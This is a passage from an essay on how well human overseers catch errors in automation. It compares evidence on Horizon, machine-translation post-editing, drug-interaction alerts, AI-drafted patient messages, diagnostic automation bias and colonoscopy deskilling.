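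Finding a bug in Horizon also did not show that it had caused a particular loss. A shortfall can come from theft, a miscount or a mistyped amount as well as from software. To clear one sub-postmaster, investigators had to follow the transactions in her branch and compare them with what the system did at the time. If a known bug left a recognisable trace in the records, they could work faster by searching for the same trace elsewhere. But they could not assume that the bug explained every shortfall, whereas the flaw in Robodebt's averaging affected every debt based on it.

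The case that 555 sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office gives some idea of the work involved. The High Court (2019) devoted roughly 140 paragraphs of its judgment on the software to the expert evidence alone, and did not reach its formal answers until paragraph 965. One appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (High Court, 2019), lists each fault and the years in which it occurred. The court ruled largely for the sub-postmasters. Their barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful expert and factual evidence.

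The judgment established that Horizon could produce false shortfalls, but it did not overturn anyone's conviction. Parliament sped up that process with a 2024 act that quashed convictions meeting set conditions, so that each person did not have to prove which bug had affected her branch. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) puts the number quashed under the act at 611. The act treated the convictions as a group because they rested on the same untrustworthy evidence, which resembles what the averaging audit did for Robodebt. But it was a decision about justice and did not explain what caused each shortfall.

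### How much judgement the overseers needed

Robodebt shows that an overseer who knows only the procedure can approve a program that is wrong in hundreds of thousands of cases. Overseeing rule-based automation therefore requires some knowledge of the subject when the rule is chosen, even if not when it is run. Robodebt's overseers needed only to know the relevant law, not to exercise domain judgement, because the written law settled the question. One competent lawyer could have resolved it once for the whole program, if officials had followed the advice.

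The Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warned in 2026 that the government's tool for assessing home care for older people frequently underestimates their needs. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the assessors who use the tool are not allowed to correct its mistakes. Their knowledge of elderly people's needs does little to guard against errors if they have no authority to act on it.

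Horizon fits the claim even less well. An experienced sub-postmaster might be sure from her knowledge of the trade that her accounts were wrong, but be unable to say why. Confirming the error took software expertise and access to the records. So rule-based automation can also require case-by-case investigation, when the code departs from its rule unpredictably. But unlike the open parts of the refund letter, every Horizon balance had a correct value, which a bookkeeper with the branch's complete records could have worked out.

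## Machine translation, the same job before and after neural networks

Unlike a Horizon balance, which had a correct value, a sentence usually has several good translations, and there is no written rule for choosing between them. This was already true when translation systems were rule-based. Translators have corrected the output of rule-based, statistical and neural systems and, most recently, large language models. In this work, which they call post-editing, they read the original beside the machine's draft and change the draft where it is wrong. Because the job has stayed roughly the same while the machines have changed, translation is the nearest thing to a direct comparison between supervising rule-based automation and supervising generative models.

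### What each kind of system gets wrong

A rule-based translation program uses a dictionary and grammar rules that people wrote by hand. If its dictionary has no entry for the idiom "to pull someone's leg", it may translate "She was pulling his leg" into French as "Elle tirait sa jambe", which means she was physically pulling on his leg. A linguist can find the gap and add the idiom, which corrects every later use of it. But an audit of the rules cannot show that the program translates well. The rules determine what the program produces, and someone who knows both languages has to judge whether it matches the meaning of the original.

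Overseers of rule-based translation therefore needed domain judgement from the start, just as overseers of generative models do. The errors were often obvious, which helped somewhat. Moorkens, Toral and colleagues (2018) note in *Translators’ Perceptions of Literary Post-editing using Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* that rule-based systems and their statistical successors tended to translate too literally. Translators complained of repeatedly correcting the same "stupid" errors.

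A statistical system learns from a large collection of existing translations which phrases usually correspond, then joins the most likely ones together. The joins are often noticeable. *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from online courses. The statistical system translated "Would you send just 10 materials that are the most suitable" into a German sentence with no verb for "send". In a physics lecture, it translated a metal spring as *Primavera*, the Portuguese word for the season. A German reader would notice the first mistake without seeing the English, and a Portuguese physics student would at least be puzzled by the second.

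A neural system uses a single network to process the whole sentence and produce the translation, and its grammar is usually much better. One of the English sentences asked what happens if a medical resident or student "wants to opt out of doing abortions". The neural system's Greek translation said "choose to do" instead of "opt out of doing". The statistical system made a grammatical mistake in the same sentence but kept the idea of opting out. The neural system's mistake is a plausible error because the Greek reads well but means the opposite of the English.

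Language models, the newest of the four, can translate on request, among many other tasks. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), a study of literary prose translated by ChatGPT, describes such output as fluent but sometimes lacking in depth or cultural sensitivity. Suppose an Arabic speaker politely addresses an older stranger as "uncle". If the English translation keeps the word, readers may take the stranger for a relative, with nothing in the English to show the mistake.

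Castilho and colleagues also counted errors. They translated 1,000 English segments, mostly single sentences, into German, Greek, Portuguese and Russian with both a statistical and a neural system. Two or three professional translators per language then marked what was wrong. Adding up the four languages gives these totals:

| Type of error | Statistical | Neural | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word endings | 2,274 | 1,799 | −21% |
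| Wrong word order | 1,098 | 691 | −37% |
| Something left out | 421 | 362 | −14% |
| Something added | 314 | 265 | −16% |
| Mistranslation | 1,593 | 1,552 | −3% |
| All errors | 5,700 | 4,669 | −18% |

The neural systems made many fewer mistakes in word order and word endings, which a reader can often see in the translation alone. Mistranslations, which can often be found only by checking the original, hardly declined, and became slightly more common in Greek and Russian. Similarly, the translators rated the neural output as more fluent in all four languages, although the differences were not statistically significant, while their ratings for accuracy were mixed and slightly favoured the statistical system in German.

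The translators also said the neural errors were harder to identify. Fewer neural sentences needed correction, but the translators worked barely faster. Their speed rose from 0.21 to 0.22 words per second in German and stayed at 0.14 in Russian. Castilho and colleagues infer that the neural sentences that did need correction took more thought. They also warn that a translator may leave a wrong but natural-sounding word in the final text.

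### Fewer errors, but a smaller share corrected

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) measured how many errors people miss when they correct a machine's translation. It repeated Yamada's 2014 study with the same English text and similar students but a newer translation system. The students had to bring a Japanese translation of a 486-word Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs to a good standard. In the earlier study, 43 students from two universities corrected a draft from Google's statistical system. In the later one, 28 students at Kansai University corrected a draft that Google's neural system had produced in June 2017.

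Both groups had about the same level of English. None of the students were training to be translators, but all were taking a practical translation course that included some post-editing. They did the work at home, and the later group had a week for it.

| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine's draft | 43 | 27 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors the average student corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
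| Major errors the average student left | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Share of major errors corrected | 77.7% | 68% |

The students caught a smaller share of the neural system's major errors, but still handed in better translations, with fewer than half as many major errors left. The neural system is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants a good Japanese text, but more worrying for someone who relies on the students to catch its mistakes.

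The neural system did not make the work feel easier. Students using it put the effort at 79% of that needed to translate from scratch, against 75% for the earlier group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They changed less of the text, however, so they seem to have spent about as much effort on fewer corrections.

One sentence accounted for 38% of the errors that remained after correction. It says that in 1996, after Apple had failed to deliver its own operating system, "Gil Amelio turned to NeXT Computer". Amelio, Apple's chief executive, was looking to NeXT for what Apple lacked. The neural system translated "turned to" with *tenshin*, a word for moving to a new career, which made it seem that Amelio had left for NeXT. The Japanese sounded natural, and most students left it unchanged. To catch the mistake, they had to know that "turn to" can mean asking for help, or know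 enough about Apple to find the move odd.

A second sentence caused a different kind of failure. In the source text, Jobs "was credited in Toy Story (1995) as an executive producer", but in the machine translation he had joined the film as a member. Students edited this sentence more than average, which suggests that many of them saw a problem. Some, however, changed it to say that Jobs had invested money in the film. Noticing an error is of limited use if the overseer doesn't know how to correct it.

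These two sentences had also been the worst for the students in 2014, so the correction rate may have fallen without any single error becoming harder to spot. Suppose that ten of the statistical draft's 31 major errors were as hard as the ten in the neural draft, and that students corrected 68% of those, or 6.8. To reach their total of 24.1, they would have had to correct 17.3 of the other 21, or 82%. The overall rate would then drop from 78% to 68% because the neural system had stopped making the easier mistakes.

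Yamada's further explanation is that the neural system makes the same kinds of mistakes as the students. When the students translated from scratch, 42% of their errors distorted the meaning, and the neural draft had a similar mix of errors. The statistical draft had many other errors that are easy to spot, such as untranslated words and faulty syntax. A student who misunderstands "turned to" will not correct a machine translation with the same mistake. According to one estimate he cites, neural systems would also have outscored these students on a standard test of English. Errors may also be harder to catch when they are rare, because people find it hard to stay alert for them.

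The experiment was limited to a single text, so one awkward sentence could weigh heavily on the result, and the two groups worked about three years apart at different universities. The neural draft had only ten major errors, so the gap between the correction rates comes to one error per student. In his conclusion, Yamada reports no significant difference in the correction rate, then explains why it was poorer. He also contradicts himself on professional standards, writing in the abstract that the neural system does not enable students to meet them and in the conclusion that it helps them do so. With both systems, the average student corrected less than 85% of errors, the benchmark he uses for professionals.

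The older system was statistical. It learned from examples and produced new text, so it too counts as a generative model, not a rule-based one. The experiment therefore compares a clumsy generative model with a fluent one. It supports the idea that fluency makes supervision more demanding, but it cannot show how students would have coped with a rule-based draft.

Within those limits, Yamada's account of the skill involved is close to the common claim about generative AI. After the 2014 study, he thought correcting machine output took mainly the ability to fix basic language errors, but after the later study he concluded that it took almost the same competence as translating the text oneself.

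### Professionals and better machines

Professional translators should do better than students, but they don't necessarily work faster when the machine improves. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 professionals correct Czech translations of English news, legal, audit and technical texts. The translations came from 13 neural systems of varying quality, and 17 other professionals then reviewed the corrected versions. Translations from the better systems needed fewer changes, but a system's automatic quality score had no clear relation to how long the translators took or to the quality of their corrected translations.

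With six of the 13 systems, correcting the draft took longer per word than translating from scratch. The timings are noisy because some translators evidently took breaks mid-document, and the researchers had to cap the thinking time they counted. Still, the result fits Castilho's finding that translators had less to correct but saved little time.

The correction did improve the text. Reviewers rated the severity of each error from zero to three. For the best system, the total averaged 0.83 per sentence without correction and 0.28 after one round of it. Translations that professionals made from scratch scored 0.61, so on this measure the best system with a professional corrector did better than a professional alone.

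Zouhar and colleagues also cite two experiments from 2013 and 2015, before neural systems became dominant, in which people who corrected machine translations without the original produced worse results than people who had it. Even then, a good command of the target language could not fully replace comparison with the original.

### Knowing the languages and knowing the subject

In translation, domain judgement has two parts, knowledge of the languages and knowledge of the text's subject. Either might have saved a student from the "turned to" error. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared people strong in one with people strong in the other. The texts were English abstracts of papers on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Three neural systems (DeepL, Systran and eTranslation) translated them into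 French. Sixteen researchers from that field corrected some of the drafts, and four translators and linguists corrected others.

The researchers labelled the machine's errors and people's changes in 24 abstracts that both groups had corrected. In the subject experts' versions, 68 of the 485 labelled items (14%) were machine errors left uncorrected, compared with 131 of 433 (30%) in the translators and linguists' versions. These totals include changes to passages that were already right. Counting only the machine's errors, the subject experts corrected about 72% and the translators and linguists about 54%.

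Much of the difference concerned technical terms. The subject experts' versions contained 1.6 terminology errors per text, against 2.6 for the translators and linguists and between 4.5 and 8.1 for the raw machine output. A linguist may see nothing wrong with a French phrase that no French researcher in the field would use. However, the translators and linguists stayed closer to the original's content. The subject experts more often left things out or wrote awkwardly, and made slightly more than twice as many changes that replaced one acceptable wording with another.

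These results are not enough to conclude that subject knowledge matters more than knowledge of languages. The researchers encouraged the subject experts to correct translations of their own papers, and an author knows what an abstract means better than other specialists do. These experts also work in the field that builds translation systems, so some may have known what mistakes to expect. The other group had only four people, including students and teachers as well as translators, and all the errors the researchers rated critical came from one text by one person. Minder and colleagues also suggest that people with training in post-editing may have followed the usual advice to make only necessary changes.

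The study makes it plausible that a qualified overseer can miss certain kinds of error. Someone fully competent in both languages can miss an error that a specialist would see at once, and the specialist may not notice that half a sentence is missing.

### What the profession asks of post-editors

In 2017, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 18587, which sets out the competence the translation industry considered necessary for post-editing. Translation companies can be certified against it. The requirements in ISO (2017) apply to full post-editing, which has to produce something comparable to a human translation, rather than light post-editing, which only has to make the text comprehensible. According to the introduction, they were needed because no machine's output was equal to human translation, so the quality of the result still depended on people.

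Yamada explains that the standard requires post-editors to have the same six competences that a companion standard requires of translators: translating, writing well in the languages concerned, doing research, understanding both cultures, using the technical tools, and understanding the subject of the text. Post-editors also need a general knowledge of machine translation and its common errors. Yamada doubts that they can meet this last requirement for long, because different systems make different errors and the systems change quickly.

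In practice, clients provide part of a specification. *LangMark* (2025), a collection of corrected translations for training and testing automatic correctors, includes the instructions its post-editors received. They had to compare each draft with the original and follow the client's style guides and glossaries, with special attention to terminology, because a general-purpose system may not use the client's approved terms. A program can check whether an approved term appears in the translation, but it is much harder to automate checking whether the rest of the sentence means what the original means.

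The standard predates the use of language models for translation, and its revision is not finished. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, writes that the work began in October 2023 and that publication was expected in October 2026. The group responsible first wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to cover generative AI, but learned that it could not change the title of an existing standard. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, nevertheless published a draft on post-editing with "non-human translation output" in its title on 11 September, and is taking comments until 11 November.

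The 2017 edition remains in force for now. The contents page DIN published for the revision lists clauses on the qualifications and competences of post-editors, questions for deciding whether a text is suitable for non-human translation, and short sections on generative AI and large language models. According to Crossley, the revised standard will still reserve the work for qualified post-editors.

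### Correcting language models, and letting them correct

There is still little research on how well people correct translations by language models. In the study from Yemen, some translators made few or no changes to ChatGPT's literary prose, and others discarded its version and wrote their own. A translator may accept a draft because it is good or because they missed its errors, so these reactions do not show how many errors got through.

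Earlier work gives some reason to suspect that a fluent draft influences the person correcting it. Moorkens and colleagues had six literary translators translate a chapter of a fantasy novel from English into Catalan, partly from scratch and partly by correcting statistical and neural drafts. All six worked fastest with the neural drafts but still preferred to translate from scratch. One, who had translated about 100 novels, said that translators may be inclined to respect the machine's suggestion more than they should. Another said that it "makes you a bit lazy". These are impressions from six people and concern style at least as much as accuracy, but they describe something like automation bias in highly skilled translators.

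Because qualified post-editors are expensive and miss errors, organisations may want to use a language model for post-editing too. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) reports that models can match human post-editors with a simple prompt. Giving the models the whole document, which a human translator would use to resolve many ambiguities, brought no consistent improvement. A model that matches humans on average will still leave some errors that someone needs to find.

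Language models also seem to rewrite good translations unnecessarily. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed 52.2% of segments, while language models given human drafts to correct, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3, rewrote between 87% and 99%. The models tended to leave overly literal passages alone and rewrite freer ones, whereas the human post-editors were slightly more likely to revise a passage the more literal it was. An editor who asks such a model to clean up a translation has to compare nearly every sentence with the original again to check that the meaning is still correct.

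## Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages and AI diagnoses

Language models now draft replies to patients' messages and suggest diagnoses, and doctors, like translators, correct the drafts. Doctors were supervising rule-based software well before that, most often when a prescribing program warned them that two drugs should not be prescribed together.

### Drug-interaction alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, a drug interaction alert system checks it against each of the patient's other drugs in a table of known interactions. Suppose a patient takes sertraline, an antidepressant, and the doctor adds tramadol, a painkiller. Together they can cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin, so the table lists the pair and a warning appears. The doctor then cancels the prescription or overrides the warning. Some systems grade their warnings. *Physicians' responses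 to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes software at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that separates relative contraindications from outright ones.

A pharmacist can check the drug-interaction table for errors, but the table doesn't determine whether a particular patient should have the drug. The patient may have taken both drugs for years without trouble, or the alternative may be worse.

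Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If the recorded reasons are accurate, these doctors accepted that the interaction was real and judged that they could manage it.

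The share of overrides that were appropriate varies widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies of various prescribing alerts, reports that expert reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, so their judgments were not just personal opinion. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software had already filtered out many unimportant alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The study then sampled 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of harms including serotonin syndrome, heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

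Drug interaction alerts are therefore evidence that overseeing rule-based automation required domain judgement. Someone who knew only the rule would have to cancel every flagged prescription, including the many that reviewers later judged to be right. The rule can be simple because its designers left the doctor to decide, at each alert, whether to prescribe the drug anyway.

Doctors also trusted machines too much before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another study, false alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors.

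Some alerts come from statistical models instead of written rules, and medical judgement may not be enough to supervise those. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not notice these error rates. As with the credit score, someone had to count outcomes across thousands of people to find them.

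### Four bad drafts among eighteen

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, and the doctor is supposed to read it, correct it and send it.

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients in an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-generated replies. Four of the replies contained serious errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed about two thirds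 of them. One doctor caught all four.

Catching the errors took quite different knowledge. One draft misspelt a medication's name, which a program could catch by checking it against the patient's drug list. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Anyone could correct that by looking up the current guidance, but only someone who knew the guidance had changed, or who habitually checked, would look it up.

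The other two were medical. In one, a patient described urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft missed them. In the other, a child had the textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The condition can cause vomiting and stomach pain, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. That advice may have been sound for a child with a virus, so to see the problem, a doctor had to read the parent's message, suspect diabetes, and notice that the draft did not mention it. Only five of the 20 doctors did. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, explains that omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

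Lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain the missed errors, because any of these doctors could have corrected a misspelt drug name, and at least 13 didn't. Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four doctors per draft therefore changed something else but left the error in, so a hospital can't treat edits as proof of careful review.

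Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The study was small, however, and the patients were fictitious, so hurrying could not harm anyone. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the results can't show how often they would have missed the clot or the diabetes when writing their own replies.

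Doctors can review a machine's text well when they have something definite to check it against. *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can judge a dictated note by whether it matches what the doctor said, but they have no such reference for a reply to a worried parent.

### How much of a draft a doctor keeps

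*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth College, examines how much work the drafts save. The researchers used 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at one large hospital. They set aside 144,000 for training models and built three test sets, of 300, 300 and 100 messages, from the rest. A language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written and estimated what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. The researchers did not time anyone editing.

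Their score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the doctor's own reply would have four, two of which are in the draft. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.29. Seegmiller and colleagues would count this as a 29% reduction in editing, assuming that deleting and adding take equal work. The doctor has to read ten sentences, delete eight and write two.

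The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians usually include, scored 0.26 on the partly synthetic set of 100 messages. On 300 real messages with replies by paid clinicians, the small models that a hospital could run itself averaged between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on how the researchers adapted them.

When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24, so a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best model's. As in translation, more than one version can be right, so a low score does not mean that a draft is wrong. A doctor who rewrites three quarters of a draft may be correcting errors or simply putting things her own way.

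The content of the replies shows a more worrying difference. These are the shares that contained each kind of material, with the models' figures averaged over three small models that had received no special adaptation:

| Content | Clinicians' replies | Models' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
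| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |

The clinicians often asked for more information, while the models usually went straight to an explanation and a plan. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require changes to her diet. A physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft was a reasonable answer to the message as written, and a reader without medical training would have had little reason to object. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". Adapting the models helped considerably, and those trained with the group's own method asked about symptoms in 29% of drafts.

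Many clinicians who were given AI-drafted replies to real patients did not use them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. In the Dutch trial described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of their 919 replies, but only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of its text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* concludes that measured time savings have been inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

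Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when the doctor has to edit less than 30% of the content. If she has to edit 75%, he thinks it may be quicker to write the reply from scratch. His estimate covers only the typing. A doctor who also has to diagnose the patient herself has done most of the difficult work before she starts editing the draft.

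### Whether experience protects

Biro and colleagues tested only qualified doctors, so their experiment can't show whether more expertise would have helped. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience, in an experiment that Sánchez describes in detail. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious the image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

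| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups scored less than three points apart, so a manager looking at those results could hardly have told the experts from the beginners. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got over half the images wrong. Expertise protected these readers, but much less than a hospital would hope if it relied on them to catch the AI's errors.

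The figures probably overstate the danger in practice. Sánchez notes that nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than with systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The figures also compare good advice with bad, so some of the fall may come from the absence of good advice.

Other reading experiments had mixed results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. The AI had marked some harmless features by mistake. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. This is weak evidence because each group had only 30 readings. Still, experts may resist a false mark more easily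 than a false category because the mark gives them a specific spot to inspect.

A missing mark may be harder to deal with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% with the AI. This study was also small, and its test set was deliberately full of errors.

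All these systems suggested a category or marked a spot, but one randomized trial used written advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult the model. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, included how to evaluate a model's output.

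The physicians who received the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that they scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. He puts the gap at 14 points rather than the 11.6 between these averages, perhaps because the researchers adjusted for other factors. If the scores cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the physicians given faulty advice scored about 23 points lower on the other three.

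These physicians had knowledge of the machine as well as domain judgement, and its errors still misled them. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The problem may also have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

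Ordinary practice may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, found that notes physicians wrote with the chatbot's help were indistinguishable from notes written without it. It concludes that the physicians were not simply adopting the model's assessments. That is reassuring, but the trial does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

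### When the model does better alone

Besides accepting too much, doctors may also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

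The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that physicians with access to the model were only slightly faster, averaging 519 seconds per case compared with 565 for the others.

If doctors using a model do worse than the model alone, their corrections may be lowering its accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor reviewing its answers corrects five of the ten errors but overrules six of the correct answers. Patients then get 89 correct diagnoses instead of 90. As the model improves, it makes fewer errors for her to correct, so she can overrule fewer correct answers before her review lowers accuracy. Domain judgement helps only if it lets her tell wrong answers from correct ones, and a general inclination to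 trust or distrust the model does not help.

This trial does not show that doctors should leave diagnosis to AI. The physicians used GPT-4 as a reference and were not asked to approve or correct a finished answer. The researchers proposed that some had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this. Someone had also already examined the patients and written down the relevant information. The Dartmouth study suggests that models, at least small ones, are weak at deciding what to ask.

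Later trials have found somewhat better results when doctors work with a model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting that the benefits are larger when physicians are trained or when the workflow makes them collaborate with the model. In its own experiment, physicians received spoken suggestions during a simulated consultation, while they were still forming their opinions. That experiment too found a sign of overreliance.

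Combining AI with radiologists has worked in breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the lighter workload does not seem to have led radiologists to miss more cancers.

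Sánchez suggests the difference arises because screening software directs the radiologist to a spot on the image that she can inspect quickly, while a language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it matches Yamada's conclusion about fluent machine translations.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

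Expertise may help doctors catch a machine's mistakes, but working with the machine may erode that expertise, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software only marks suspicious spots on the screen, so the evidence applies to language models only by analogy.

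Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI might have "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour" (quoted by HMP Global Learning Network).

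The main criticism is of the study's design. It did not assign patients at random, and Sánchez notes that a general trend, a seasonal effect or a change in the mix of patients could have caused some or all of the fall. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss.

In a newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no significant drop in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI software. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after, with no significant change. For inexperienced doctors, it rose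 from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. It was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors still used the software for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegians had given it up altogether. The Polish doctors may have slackened because they were used to the software's help, and might have recovered once it was gone completely. The Norwegian study's weaknesses include its reliance on doctors' own estimates of polyp size and the very few colonoscopies that some of the inexperienced doctors performed in the last phase. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse between the first and last phases and three got better.

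Even a temporary lapse would matter for supervision, because the overseer works while the machine is in use. One commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre said that AI still finds more cancers overall, but that it would be a problem if experts put less effort into their own decisions because of it.

Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software mainly to trainees and early-career doctors because they gained the most from it. But in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most.

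## Court filings and consultants' reports, from checks anyone can do to checks only an expert can do

A reader can check part of a legal brief or a consultant's report by looking up the sources in its footnotes, while a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis often has nothing to compare it with. How much the reader needs to know depends on what she is checking.

Suppose a lawyer's brief for the customer with the faulty coat states that a shop refusing a refund must prove the goods were sound when it delivered them, and cites a judgment. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the judgment exists. Checking whether it supports the claim requires reading it and understanding what the court decided. A specialist in consumer law might know without looking it up that the claim is too broad. It is harder still to tell whether the argument is right for this customer, because that may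 depend on a fact the brief leaves out.

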